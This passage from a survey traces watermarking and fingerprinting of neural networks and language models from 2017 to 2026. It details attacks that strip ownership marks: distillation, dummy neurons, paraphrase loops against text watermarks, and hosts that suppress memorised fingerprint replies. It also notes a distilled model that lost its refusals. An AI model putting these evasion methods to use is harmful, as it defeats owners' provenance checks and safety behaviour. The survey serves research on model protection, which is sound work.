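In these experiments, the copier could fine-tune with as much data and for as many rounds as the original training used. Marks built in from the start of training held up about equally well under four kinds of fine-tuning, while marks added to a finished network held up less well. This difference helps an owner whose rival adds a second set of secret pictures, because after further training the owner's mark remained and the rival's had largely gone.

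In three tests, the researchers retrained marked networks for a different set of images, and 72, 62 and 24 of the 100 answers survived. To check this, they had to put the network's original output layer back, which someone with only query access cannot do. All the fine-tuning used the small adjustments typical of the end of training, which keep the weights close to where they were, but a copier could make larger ones.

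### Borders that nobody planted

Planting a mark requires changing the model, so it is too late to mark one that is already in use. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) instead uses a trait that every trained classifier has. A classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. Two networks trained independently agree on most ordinary photographs, because both are usually right, but the borders between their regions are in different places.

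IPGuard starts from a training picture, takes the label to which the owner's network gives the lowest probability, and alters the picture until the network ranks that label first by a chosen margin. If the margin is too small, light fine-tuning changes the answer, and if it is too large, independent networks start to give the same answer. The fingerprint consists of 100 such pictures and their labels. The examiner only needs to query a network and see the label it returns for each picture. Computing the pictures took 38 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network and about two hours for an ImageNet network.

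Cao and colleagues made derived models by fine-tuning, retraining and pruning, and compared them with independently trained ones. The table shows the percentage of the 100 labels on which each group agreed with the owner's network. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Images | Derived models | Their agreement | Independent models | Their agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 71 to 100 | 80 | 0 to 9 |
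| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 99 to 100 | 80 | 0 to 2 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 90 to 100 | 10 | 0 to 1 |

The gap is wide in every row. The evidence is weakest for ImageNet, where none of the ten independent networks shared the owner's architecture. This matters because on CIFAR-10 the highest-scoring independent network had the same architecture as the owner's. Zero false alarms in ten networks is also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a false positive rate of up to 26 percent.

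This test covered only routine changes. Cao and colleagues suggested that distillation might move the decision boundaries enough to escape detection, but did not try it. They expected an "arms race" that would last until stealing a model and evading the test cost more than training one from scratch.

### Eleven schemes, one set of attacks

Each of these teams had chosen the attacks used to test its own method. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes, including those of Uchida and Adi, against the same large set of attacks. They did not test IPGuard. The attacks altered the images before they reached the network, altered the network's weights, or used distillation.

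The attacker knew which scheme the owner had used but not its settings. An attack succeeded only if the copy lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy and its score for the mark fell below a threshold. Lukas and colleagues tested 20 to 30 unmarked networks and set the threshold so that about 5 percent of such networks would pass by chance. An owner using Uchida's scheme had to recover about 58 of 100 bits. An owner using Adi's scheme needed 16 of 100 agreed answers on CIFAR-10 and only one on ImageNet. A court would probably want a false positive rate below 1 in 20, but a stricter threshold would make the marks even easier to remove.

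No scheme withstood all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, copiers could remove any of the marks and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet they lost at most two points, or three for the most resistant scheme. Different marks failed for different reasons:

- Adi's scheme assumes that the secret pictures reach the network unchanged. On CIFAR-10, blurring every incoming picture was enough to defeat it, at almost no cost. The same trick failed on ImageNet.
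- Uchida's scheme reads only the average filter, which anyone with the weights can calculate without the key. An adaptive attack that exploits this was the only change to the weights that removed the mark on both image sets.
- Marks in the weights also assume that the copier keeps the weights. Distillation produces new ones, and if the new network has a different architecture, the key doesn't even fit.

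The most effective single attack was a form of distillation that starts from a network someone else has trained for another task. Lukas and colleagues call it transfer learning, although it differs from Adi's test, which moved the marked network itself to a new task. The attack removed all eleven marks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it removed all eleven only when combined with a second technique, which stops the network from treating any label as certain.

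For ImageNet, this attack took about 23 hours on one rented processor and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training a network from scratch. It also needed at least 500,000 unlabelled pictures of the right kind. Lukas and colleagues concluded that the price of computing would not deter anyone. The cost assumption therefore failed for these networks, and owners were still protected by the difficulty of collecting suitable data. These results are weak evidence about networks that cost millions to train.

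### Neurons that change nothing

The $10 attack still required data, computing time and a small loss of accuracy. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that requires none of these, for marks that an examiner reads with access to the network's weights. The attack, neural structural obfuscation, adds a group of dummy neurons that leaves the network's output unchanged for every possible input. Uchida and colleagues had not tested this kind of change in 2017.

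The simplest dummy neuron has outgoing weights of zero, so nothing it computes reaches the next layer. Others work in groups. Two new neurons may compute the same number and pass it on with weights of 0.4 and −0.4, which cancel. Two neurons may also replace an existing one that has an outgoing weight of 0.6, if both compute its value and their outgoing weights, such as 0.9 and −0.3, add up to 0.6.

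In Uchida's scheme, one extra neuron in the layer before the marked one lengthens the averaged list from 576 numbers to 585. The key still has 576 numbers per row, so the examiner can't carry out the calculation. Verification failed because of such a mismatch in eight of the nine schemes that Yan and colleagues tested. They then discarded the neurons with the smallest weights until the sizes matched, so that the examiner could run the calculation. Adding fewer than 5 percent dummy neurons still removed the mark in most cases. In one network, the message "this is my signature" came out as gibberish with half its bits wrong. The reported performance of all nine networks was identical before and after the dummy neurons were added.

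A dummy neuron that sends nothing to the next layer is like a variable that no later line reads, such as the `boolean debug = false;` that JPlag's normalization deletes. Neither changes the result, but both disrupt comparisons that depend on position. A watermark check is more fragile than a plagiarism detector, because an inserted statement breaks only the matches that span it, whereas a dummy neuron can misalign the key with all the weights that follow. The canceling groups are harder to remove than dead statements. They resemble a program that adds 5 to a total and later subtracts it. The total depends on both lines, so a search for unread variables would keep them.

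Yan and colleagues also tested a cleanup, in which an examiner who knows the attack looks for neurons whose incoming weights are proportional to each other and merges them, layer by layer. This removed the dummy neurons, but all nine marks remained unreadable because the copier had also rescaled the neurons. Only an examiner who had the original model could undo the rescaling. The owner of a stolen model usually has the original, so this requirement is rarely a problem. But an examiner with both models can also compare their weights directly, without any mark.

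Three years later, *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a fuller cleanup tool, Canon. The dummy neurons a copier adds must cancel out everywhere the network uses their output, or the network's behavior would change. Canon runs sample inputs through the suspect network to find neurons that are redundant in this sense, merges them and adjusts every later layer that uses their output. It needs neither the original model nor details of the attack. Canon made the marks readable again in every test, without loss of accuracy, even when the researchers combined several kinds of dummy neuron and spread them across branching networks.

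These tests covered only image networks built from filters. The result doesn't transfer directly to language models, because Canon does not carry its corrections across attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. Like Nocte, the defense that rewrites student programs into a standard structure, Canon reverses a known family of changes.

### What later work kept

All three ideas are still used in work on language models, some under new names. Xu and colleagues group marks in the weights and secret triggers together as "invasive" fingerprints, and call natural traits "intrinsic". The secret triggers are now questions instead of pictures. The borders between labels don't carry over directly, since a language model writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list, but some intrinsic methods still search for inputs that draw a distinctive reply.

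Later researchers also accepted much of the criticism by Lukas and colleagues. For example, Nasery and colleagues test fingerprints in language models against adaptive attacks. But they assume that the copier has no other model of equal quality, which excludes some copiers who could use distillation, the most effective type of attack in the 2021 test.

Designers of marks in the weights have changed their methods less. Jiang and colleagues noted in 2026 that most schemes meant to be robust still rely on finding the mark at fixed positions, an assumption that dummy neurons had broken in 2023.

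## 2023 to 2026: watermarks in what a model writes

The watermarks of Uchida and Adi identify a network. Since 2023, developers of language models have also had practical ways to mark the text a model writes, mainly to recognize machine-written essays, news and spam. These marks do little to help an owner whose weights are stolen, but they can expose distillation, which no comparison of weights can detect.

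### The green list

A language model writes one token at a time. Here a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model gives each of the 50,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, changed this last stage as follows:

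1. Seed a random number generator with a hash of the previous token.
2. Use the generator to split the vocabulary into a "green list", which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a "red list" with the rest.
3. Add a constant δ to the score of every green token, then calculate the probabilities and draw a token as usual.

The lists change with every new token, so no word is always green. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, δ = 2 would raise the green word's share of their combined probability from 50 to 88 percent. A word that the context makes almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", stays almost certain even when it is red.

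The detector needs the hash function, which the developer can keep secret, but not the model. It recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit a green token with about a share γ of the words. For a text of *T* tokens of which *G* are green, the z-score gives the distance from that expectation in standard deviations:

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

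With a green share of 0.25, about 50 tokens in a 200-token text would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.124. If the detector counts 100 green tokens, z is 50 / 6.124 = 8.2, which practically never happens by chance. If somebody then rewords the text and 65 green tokens remain, z falls to 15 / 6.124 = 2.45, a score that about one unwatermarked text in 140 would reach.

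Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. The original text scores well above it, but the reworded one would have needed 75 green tokens to exceed it. The detector checks each text once instead of comparing every pair, so in a class of 615 students who each hand in one essay, it would produce about 0.02 false alarms at a threshold of 4. Lowering the threshold to 2.4 to catch the reworded copy would flag about four innocent students.

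These rates assume each token is drawn independently. Someone who writes about Barack Obama repeats the same two words, and if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", each repetition raises the score. Counting each pair of words only once prevents this. In a test with a small model, a green share of one half and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4 percent of watermarked 200-token texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorized, where the watermark had few choices to influence.

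Replacing one token can change how both it and the next token are counted, because the next token's lists depend on it. Similarly, inserting a statement into a program changes every hash that spans it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if a copier who knows the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way, the text still has a z-score of 6.3. To remove the watermark, that copier must change about a quarter of the tokens, and one who does not know the lists must change about half. These figures are for a strict version that never uses a red token. The usual version has some red tokens from the start, so fewer changes are enough to remove the watermark.

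### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text was the first such watermark in a product with millions of users. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it picks each token by tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them. A secret function, which depends on a key and the four preceding tokens, gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners meet in further rounds, each with a new function, until one token is left. The detector recalculates these numbers for a document and averages them. The average is about one half for ordinary text and somewhat higher for watermarked text.

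Unlike the green list, the tournament can leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose "cold" has a probability of 60 percent and "chilly" 40 percent. Two draws give "cold" twice in 36 percent of cases, "chilly" twice in 16 percent and one of each in 48 percent. Averaged over all possible keys, each word wins half of the mixed cases, so "cold" keeps its original 36 + 24 = 60 percent. Only someone who has the key can see the pattern.

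Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on users of its Gemini chatbot. Across about 20 million replies, the share of approving ratings differed by 0.01 percent between watermarked and ordinary replies, which is within chance. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced a version of SynthID-Text for future Claude models, to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Several other major developers have committed to watermarks of their own.

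Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Code usually carries less of the watermark than other text, because a program often works only with one exact wording. So the method will help teachers least with the programs that students hand in. The company also plans a public service for checking texts, which will be useful to honest readers. But a copier could use it as Mossad used MOSS, changing a text repeatedly until the score is low enough.

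### Can someone always remove the watermark?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish two goals. A weak watermark withstands a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. An attacker with limited computing power can remove a strong watermark only by making the text clearly worse. They proved that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. Boaz Barak, a co-author, had also helped write the 2001 proof that no scheme can watermark every program.

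Their argument starts from the fact that an attacker does not have to preserve what the text says. A student with a generated essay would be just as happy with a different essay that earns the same grade. The assumptions are these:

1. The attacker can judge whether one text answers the request as well as another.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a long enough series of them can lead from any good answer to any other.

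Under these assumptions, an attacker who keeps making small changes and rejects those that lower the quality eventually arrives at a text that is almost independent of the original, and therefore of the key. A detector with a low false positive rate rarely flags texts that are independent of the key, so it will rarely flag this one. The proof covers schemes that nobody has invented yet, and the attacker does not need to know which scheme the developer uses.

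Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging a text is easier than writing it, so even the watermarked model could act as the judge. They defend the second by arguing that it fails only where watermarks fail too. If a request has a single correct answer, nobody can vary the answer, so the developer can't hide a signal in it.

They also tried the attack on three watermarking schemes with Llama 2 7B. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, at −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but these ratings cover only texts on which the attack had succeeded.

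Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, including Amit Sahai, another author of the 2001 proof, tested the assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). For the first, they compared automatic judges with people on 795 altered texts. The best judge scored 77 percent on the F1 measure, which combines missed cases and false alarms. For the second, they altered texts in up to 1,000 steps and asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. The models could tell in all 4,555 trials, so the changes had not moved the texts far enough from their starting points.

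They then ran attacks of this kind on three watermarking schemes. On average the attacks removed the watermark in 26 percent of cases, but in only 10.5 percent if the text also had to satisfy human reviewers.

The theorem still holds, but the experiments show that attackers with the tools of early 2025 did not meet its assumptions. This is some comfort to developers, though less than the low success rates suggest. An attacker can remove a watermark long before the text loses all resemblance to the original. The 26 percent figure is also an average over all types of edit, and an attacker would choose the best one. Judges have probably improved too, as models have become much better since then, and Zhang and colleagues expected such progress to favor the attacker.

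Both groups assume that the attacker has no equally good model without a watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is becoming less realistic as models with public weights catch up. An attacker with such a model can have it write the text.

### Watermarks trained into the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights does not need these attacks, because the green list and the tournament are part of the developer's software, not the weights. The owner therefore needs a model that produces the watermark by itself.

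Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, used distillation to train a model to generate watermarked text by itself. The teacher was Llama 2 7B with a watermark added by software, and the student was the same model without that software. One method trained the student to match the teacher's watermarked probabilities for each next token. The other trained it on 640,000 watermarked texts that the teacher had generated.

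Both methods worked well for simple watermarks. For the green-list watermark, the median p-value of a 200-token text, meaning the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, was about 7 in a billion with the first method and 8 in 10 million with the second. When the green list depended on the last two tokens instead of one, the median rose to 0.1, which is close to useless for detection. This watermark is harder to learn because the model needs a separate list for every context, and there are far more pairs of tokens than single tokens. The student's text was also somewhat less fluent than the unmarked model's.

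Gu and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues measured this loss for several schemes and after other everyday changes. The table shows the percentage of 200-token texts in which a detector with a 5 percent false positive rate still found the watermark. GaussMark, the second scheme, adds random noise to some of the model's weights and later tests whether a text fits that noise.

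| Change to the marked model | Green list, trained in | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98 to 99 | 95 to 97 |
| Pruning of half the weights | 98 to 100 | 91 to 97 |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50 | 68 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning on general text, 500 steps | 35 | 48 |
| Fine-tuning on general text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 29 |

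Quantization and pruning are meant to preserve the model's behavior, so they preserve the watermark too. Fine-tuning on general text removed most of it after 500 steps, a tenth of the number Gu and colleagues had used to plant it, even though the aim wasn't to hide anything. A copier can therefore remove most of the watermark by doing what many honest users do anyway, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model.

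More training makes the watermark last longer. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a much smaller model on about 9 billion tokens of watermarked predictions instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on general text, the detector caught 84 percent of its texts instead of 73 percent. They doubt that this is enough, and doing the same with a large model would be expensive. *WAPITI* (2024) instead edits the watermark of a base model into its fine-tuned versions, and reports that this defends against removal by fine-tuning, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Some owners also use a watermark in the weights as a model fingerprint, and researchers attacked one such fingerprint in 2025.

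Because a model can learn a watermark from text alone, an outsider can also train another model to produce that watermark. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on watermarked replies from a chat version of Llama 2 that refused every harmful request in their test. Alpaca-7B then answered 71 percent of such requests, and its harmful replies had a median p-value of 0.002 on the watermark test. A reply with that p-value would not pass a threshold of z = 4, but it would look suspicious to an examiner using a looser one.

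Someone who studies enough watermarked text can estimate which words the watermark favors, then avoid them to hide a text's origin or use them to blame someone else. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks of this kind, including their own, have both weaknesses. Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark can help show that a machine wrote a text but should not serve as proof of which model did.

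### Traces of distillation

Models learn watermarks easily, which is a problem for anyone who relies on watermarks to identify an author but helps the owner of a model that someone else distills. A copier who trains a student on the teacher's replies avoids every mark in the teacher's weights, but if the replies carry a watermark, the student picks up some of it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect radioactivity, a term that Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced in 2020 for altered images that leave a trace in any classifier trained on them.

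Sander and colleagues had a chat version of Llama 2 7B write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama 1 7B, on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. The ordinary detector picked up very little in the fine-tuned model's replies, because the trace appears only after word sequences that were in its training data. So they tested the model on those sequences.

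An owner with access to the student's weights feeds it watermarked text and checks whether the token it predicts at each position is green. An owner with only query access sends it watermarked questions and scores only the tokens in its replies that follow a sequence common in the teacher's text. The query test scored 600,000 tokens, which takes about 10,000 questions. The table shows how much of the student's training text had to be watermarked for a clear result.

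| Owner's access to the student | Owner kept the copied replies | Owner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 percent (p below 10<sup>−30</sup>) | 5 percent (p below 10<sup>−5</sup>) |
| Queries | 1 percent (p below 10<sup>−10</sup>) | 10 percent (p below 10<sup>−5</sup>) |

The right-hand column is the realistic case, since a copier can spread the requests over many accounts. Even in that case, if a tenth of the fine-tuning text came from the teacher, a test by query gives a p-value far below the green-list detector's usual threshold.

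The owner can easily get a false alarm, though. A model often repeats phrases from the question, and if the question is watermarked, those phrases are full of green words. When Sander and colleagues counted such repetitions, the query test gave an innocent model an average p-value below 10<sup>−30</sup>. After they excluded the repetitions, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for an innocent model. For much the same reason, MOSS ignores code that the teacher handed out.

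*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) adds that the p-values are valid only if the watermark biases each token separately. The test gave p-values of 0.93 and 0.76 for two schemes that do this, but for WaterMax, which does not, it gave a false alarm with a p-value of one in a million.

A copier can weaken the trace by fine-tuning the student again on text that people wrote. When Sander and colleagues did this, the p-value rose from about 10<sup>−15</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup>, which is still very strong evidence. The strength of the trace also depends on how many preceding tokens determine the watermark's green list. With 30,000 scored tokens and a student trained only on watermarked text, the p-value was about 10<sup>−44</sup> with one preceding token, 10<sup>−10</sup> with two and 0.04 with four. Short contexts recur more often in the training text, so the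 student learns them better.

Adaptive attacks do much more damage. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried rewording the teacher's text before training and counteracting the inherited bias while the trained student generates text. Targeted rewording and the counteracting step each removed the inherited watermark completely, across several schemes and pairs of models. The counteracting step needed little computation and preserved what the student had learned. Sander and colleagues' test assumes that the copier makes little change to the teacher's text or the student.

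Several groups returned to the problem in 2026, when companies and security researchers were reporting that competitors harvested replies on a large scale. The most valuable replies for training a student contain a model's step-by-step reasoning. *TextSeal* (2026) tested three watermarks, including SynthID-Text, by training a student on watermarked reasoning, leaving out problems the student could already solve. A test with access to the student's weights detected all three. These watermarks depended on three preceding tokens, so the weak result that Sander and colleagues got with four does not rule out a trace from the watermarks now in use.

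In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) use a stand-in for the student model to predict which tokens will make the signal easiest to detect after training, rather than relying on the student to absorb an ordinary watermark. In mathematics, dialogue and programming, this gave stronger evidence than earlier methods for the same loss of quality, even when they did not know the student's architecture.

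A student model can also learn from a teacher's grades on its answers, without reading any of the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) hides a code in these grades, which then appears in the form of the student's answers and in how it solves problems. The trace was still detectable after continued training, but targeted removal reduced it further. *Watermark Basins* (2026) offers a new test for owners who can only query a suspect model. It reports only one known earlier method for this setting, which counts the favored words in the suspect's replies.

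Even a clear trace shows only that watermarked text was in the student's training data, not how it got there. Sander and colleagues mention paid workers who use a chatbot to write the training examples they were hired to produce, and a developer who collects text from the web may take in a competitor's replies by accident. Such traces will become more common as more companies watermark everything their models write. The share of watermarked text and records of who requested the replies would therefore matter in a public accusation of distillation. Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the user, so it cannot supply those records.

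## 2024 to 2026: fingerprints checked by questioning a model

A watermark in a model's replies can expose a rival who trained on them. Copied weights leave a more direct trace, because the copy still holds what the original memorized and writes much as the original did. An owner who can query a suspected copy can look for this trace by asking secret questions or by examining ordinary replies.

### Planting a question and its reply

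A language model can be fingerprinted with secret questions that have fixed replies, much as Adi and colleagues used secret pictures. In early experiments for *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), models had trouble reproducing such pairs after extensive fine-tuning. The researchers then worded the pairs as instructions, because a model seems to need only a few examples to learn a new instruction. Each question is a request to decrypt a secret string, with a hint that the message is a fingerprint, and the reply is the agreed decryption. The researchers reported that these pairs survived large-scale fine-tuning and took little effort to plant.

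Chain & Hash, which Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem introduced in 2024, uses unusual but natural questions with one-word replies. According to Nasery and colleagues, a cryptographic procedure picks each reply, which makes it hard for someone to choose a word after seeing how another person's model answers. During training, the owner surrounds each question with random tokens so that the model learns to reply even when the question appears within other text.

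Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, asked how many question-and-reply pairs one model can hold. An owner may need many, because proving ownership can reveal a question and so use it up, as with Adi's pictures. With natural questions and random words as replies, the model's performance dropped sharply after 256 pairs. The researchers suspected that a random word is so improbable after a natural question that planting it distorts the model.

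Their method, Perinucleus, picks a reply that is uncommon but sensible. The owner ranks the model's possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches 80 percent, and draws one of the next three at random. Suppose that after a question about breakfast the model gives "coffee" 50 percent, "tea" 20, "juice" 12, "milk" 6, "water" 4 and "cocoa" 3. The first three add up to 82 percent, so the reply is "milk", "water" or "cocoa". The owner then fine-tunes the model to give that word, keeping the weights close to the original. The researchers planted 24,576 question-and-reply pairs in Llama 3.1 8B without significantly lowering its benchmark scores. When they planted 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on other data, more than 60 percent survived.

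Large numbers also protect innocent developers. An unrelated model cannot know which of the three candidates the owner drew, so it matches a given pair with a probability of at most 1/3. If the owner plants *M* pairs and claims the model when more than *m* of them match, the false positive rate is at most

exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/3)²)

With 16 pairs and a threshold of 8, the formula guarantees only a rate below 41 percent. With 1,024 pairs and a proportionally equal threshold of 512, it guarantees a rate below 10<sup>−24</sup>. An owner with many pairs can therefore lose nearly half of them to fine-tuning and still make a safe claim.

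An owner who supplies several hosts (companies that run the model and sell its replies) can plant different pairs in each copy to find out whose copy leaked. Hosts could respond by pooling their copies and refusing any question on which the copies disagree. The researchers counter this by assigning each pair to a random selection of copies, so that some pairs occur in all the pooled ones. With 2,048 copies and groups of three colluding hosts, the owner almost always identified a member of the group once each copy held about 500 pairs. The number of pairs needed rises steeply with the size of the group, but each additional copy adds to the group's computing costs. Planting so many sets takes a lot of computing if each needs its own training run. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, instead trained a separate network that turns a written description of a question and reply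 directly into a small change to the weights.

### Finding odd questions in a finished model

ProFLingo and RoFL need no change to the model, so an owner can use them after release. Like IPGuard, which searched for pictures near the borders between labels, they look for inputs that already produce a distinctive reply. An automatic search replaces tokens in the input until the wanted reply becomes likely. ProFLingo puts the resulting string before a common-knowledge question, so that the model answers, for example, that the sun rises in the north. RoFL starts from random tokens and takes the model's own reply as the target. It then adjusts the question until models derived from the original give that reply too. According to Xu and colleagues, RoFL also searches under several system prompts, the instructions a host puts before every conversation, so that the question will work whatever the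 host's instructions are.

### How well the pairs survive ordinary fine-tuning

Later tests of the planted pairs gave conflicting results. Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *KinGuard*, fine-tuned marked models on three common datasets. On Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, this erased all the Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash pairs. On Qwen2.5 7B, between 12.5 and 87.5 percent of the Instructional Fingerprinting pairs survived, but at most 10 percent of the Chain & Hash pairs did. ProFLingo's questions, which they tested only on Llama 2, still worked in 74 to 100 percent of cases. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, report average success rates of 52.1 percent for Instructional Fingerprinting and 58.3 percent for Chain & Hash on 48 derived models.

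But Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on a similar dataset removed none of the pairs from either scheme. They had planted the pairs by adjusting all the model's weights. *CTCC* (2025), which also reported Instructional Fingerprinting falling to zero on two Llama models, had used LoRA, which needs less computation and trains only a small add-on to the weights. The paper gives this as a possible reason for the result. So a planted pair may well survive everyday fine-tuning if the owner plants it thoroughly. Apart from Fu and colleagues, the teams that ran these tests were all promoting a competing scheme, so they had little incentive to make the older ones work as well as possible.

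### Comparing ordinary replies

The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* needs no secret question. It works as follows:

1. The examiner sends the suspect model up to 3,000 short random prompts and records the first token of each reply. The prompts leave room for choice, unlike "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue with "be".
2. The examiner sends the same prompts to the supposed parent and to several control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of the suspect.
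3. For the parent and for each control, the examiner calculates the share of prompts on which its token agrees with the suspect's.
4. The test reports descent only if the parent's share is significantly higher than every control's.

Suppose the parent agrees with the suspect on 40 percent of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 30 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is about eight standard errors. Even a gap of about 2 points would be significant.

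The researchers tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with up to four billion weights. The test found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships, and 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real. Using more prompts uncovered more descendants but also produced more false positives, because a large sample makes even a slight resemblance statistically significant, and models can resemble each other just because they trained on similar data. When the examiner named a single suspected parent in advance, almost every positive result was correct.

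The test's precision (the share of reported relationships that are real) depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, it fell to 55 percent in one collection and below 10 percent in the other, which included specialized models for medicine and programming. Two independent medical models resemble each other more than either resembles a general chatbot, so a careless or dishonest accuser who uses only chatbots as controls can make one look like a copy of the other. The researchers also assumed that the copier does not try to evade the test, and left adaptive attacks for later work.

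LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to eight fixed questions, provides much weaker evidence of descent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which proposes a rival method, retested LLMmap and found that it ranked the true parent first for only 5 of 22 suspect models.

### Ten schemes against an informed host

Nearly all the tests so far involved copiers who weren't trying to hide anything. Nasery and colleagues, three of whom had helped to design Perinucleus, attacked ten schemes, including their own. They assumed that the host of the copied model knows everything except the owner's random choices. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly one or eight billion weights, and 16 or 128 questions per model. They report that all checks failed for eight of the ten schemes, and they attribute this to four weaknesses.

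Seven of the schemes rely on exact matching, which assumes that the host passes on the model's most likely words. But the host runs the software that picks each word and can block the most likely reply. The simplest attack made 80 percent of checks on Instructional Fingerprinting fail when the owner required the reply to begin with the right text. When the owner accepted the secret word anywhere in the reply, only 38 percent failed, but a more thorough attack raised this to 87.5 percent. Blocking likely words also makes the host's ordinary answers worse, especially short factual ones, where the most likely word is usually correct.

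Overconfidence removes most of this disadvantage, because a model assigns far higher probabilities to a memorized reply than to ordinary text. The host sees these probabilities and can interfere only where they are abnormally high, which leaves most customers' replies unchanged. Exploiting the two weaknesses together defeated every check on Instructional Fingerprinting and reduced the model's usefulness by less than 5 percent.

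Fingerprinting schemes that optimize their questions are easier to detect because the questions look unnatural. This is usually measured by perplexity. A text has a perplexity of 100 if each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 100 equally likely ones. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Two collections of ordinary instructions averaged 124 and 173, Chain & Hash questions 168 and Instructional Fingerprinting questions 245, while ProFLingo's were above 5,200. A host can refuse questions with such high perplexity without inconveniencing ordinary users. Nasery and colleagues recognized nearly all of RoFL's questions with only a small model and almost no loss of usefulness.

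Schemes whose replies have something in common are vulnerable to leaked statistics. One scheme trains a model to use a green-list watermark only in replies on a single topic, such as health. The secret is safe only if the watermark stays within that topic, and in the test it did not. About 35 percent of texts that began with a common English word, on no particular topic, had a p-value below 0.01, so the host could learn some of the favored words and counteract the watermark. Planted replies can leak as well. In the KinGuard tests, an automatic search for memorized text detected Instructional Fingerprinting 100 percent of the time and Chain & Hash 50 percent of the time.

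The table shows Nasery and colleagues' results. The last column gives the relative drop in accuracy on their four benchmarks.

| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Main weaknesses | Failed checks, percent | Usefulness lost, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | "Decryption" of a secret string | Exact matching, overconfidence, unnatural questions | 100 | under 5 |
| Chain & Hash | Hash-chosen word | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100 | under 6 |
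| Perinucleus | Uncommon but sensible word | Exact matching, overconfidence, leaked statistics | 100 | under 5 |
| ImF | Longer reply that suits the question | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100 | about 5 |
| FPEdit | Short phrase edited into the weights | Exact matching | 100 | about 10 |
| EditMF | Hero of an invented novel | Exact matching | 94 | almost none |
| MergePrint | Planted reply to an optimized question | Exact matching, overconfidence, unnatural questions | 100 | none |
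| ProFLingo | Wrong answer to an optimized question | Unnatural questions | 100 | none |
| RoFL | Model's own reply to an optimized question | Unnatural questions | 100 | none |
| Topic watermark | Green-list words in replies on one topic | Leaked statistics | 65 | 8 |

The summary figures slightly favor the attacker. When the owner accepted the expected reply anywhere in the model's output, 95 percent of Chain & Hash checks and about 90 percent of FPEdit checks failed. About 70 percent of EditMF checks on a Llama model failed when the owner could ask each question in several wordings.

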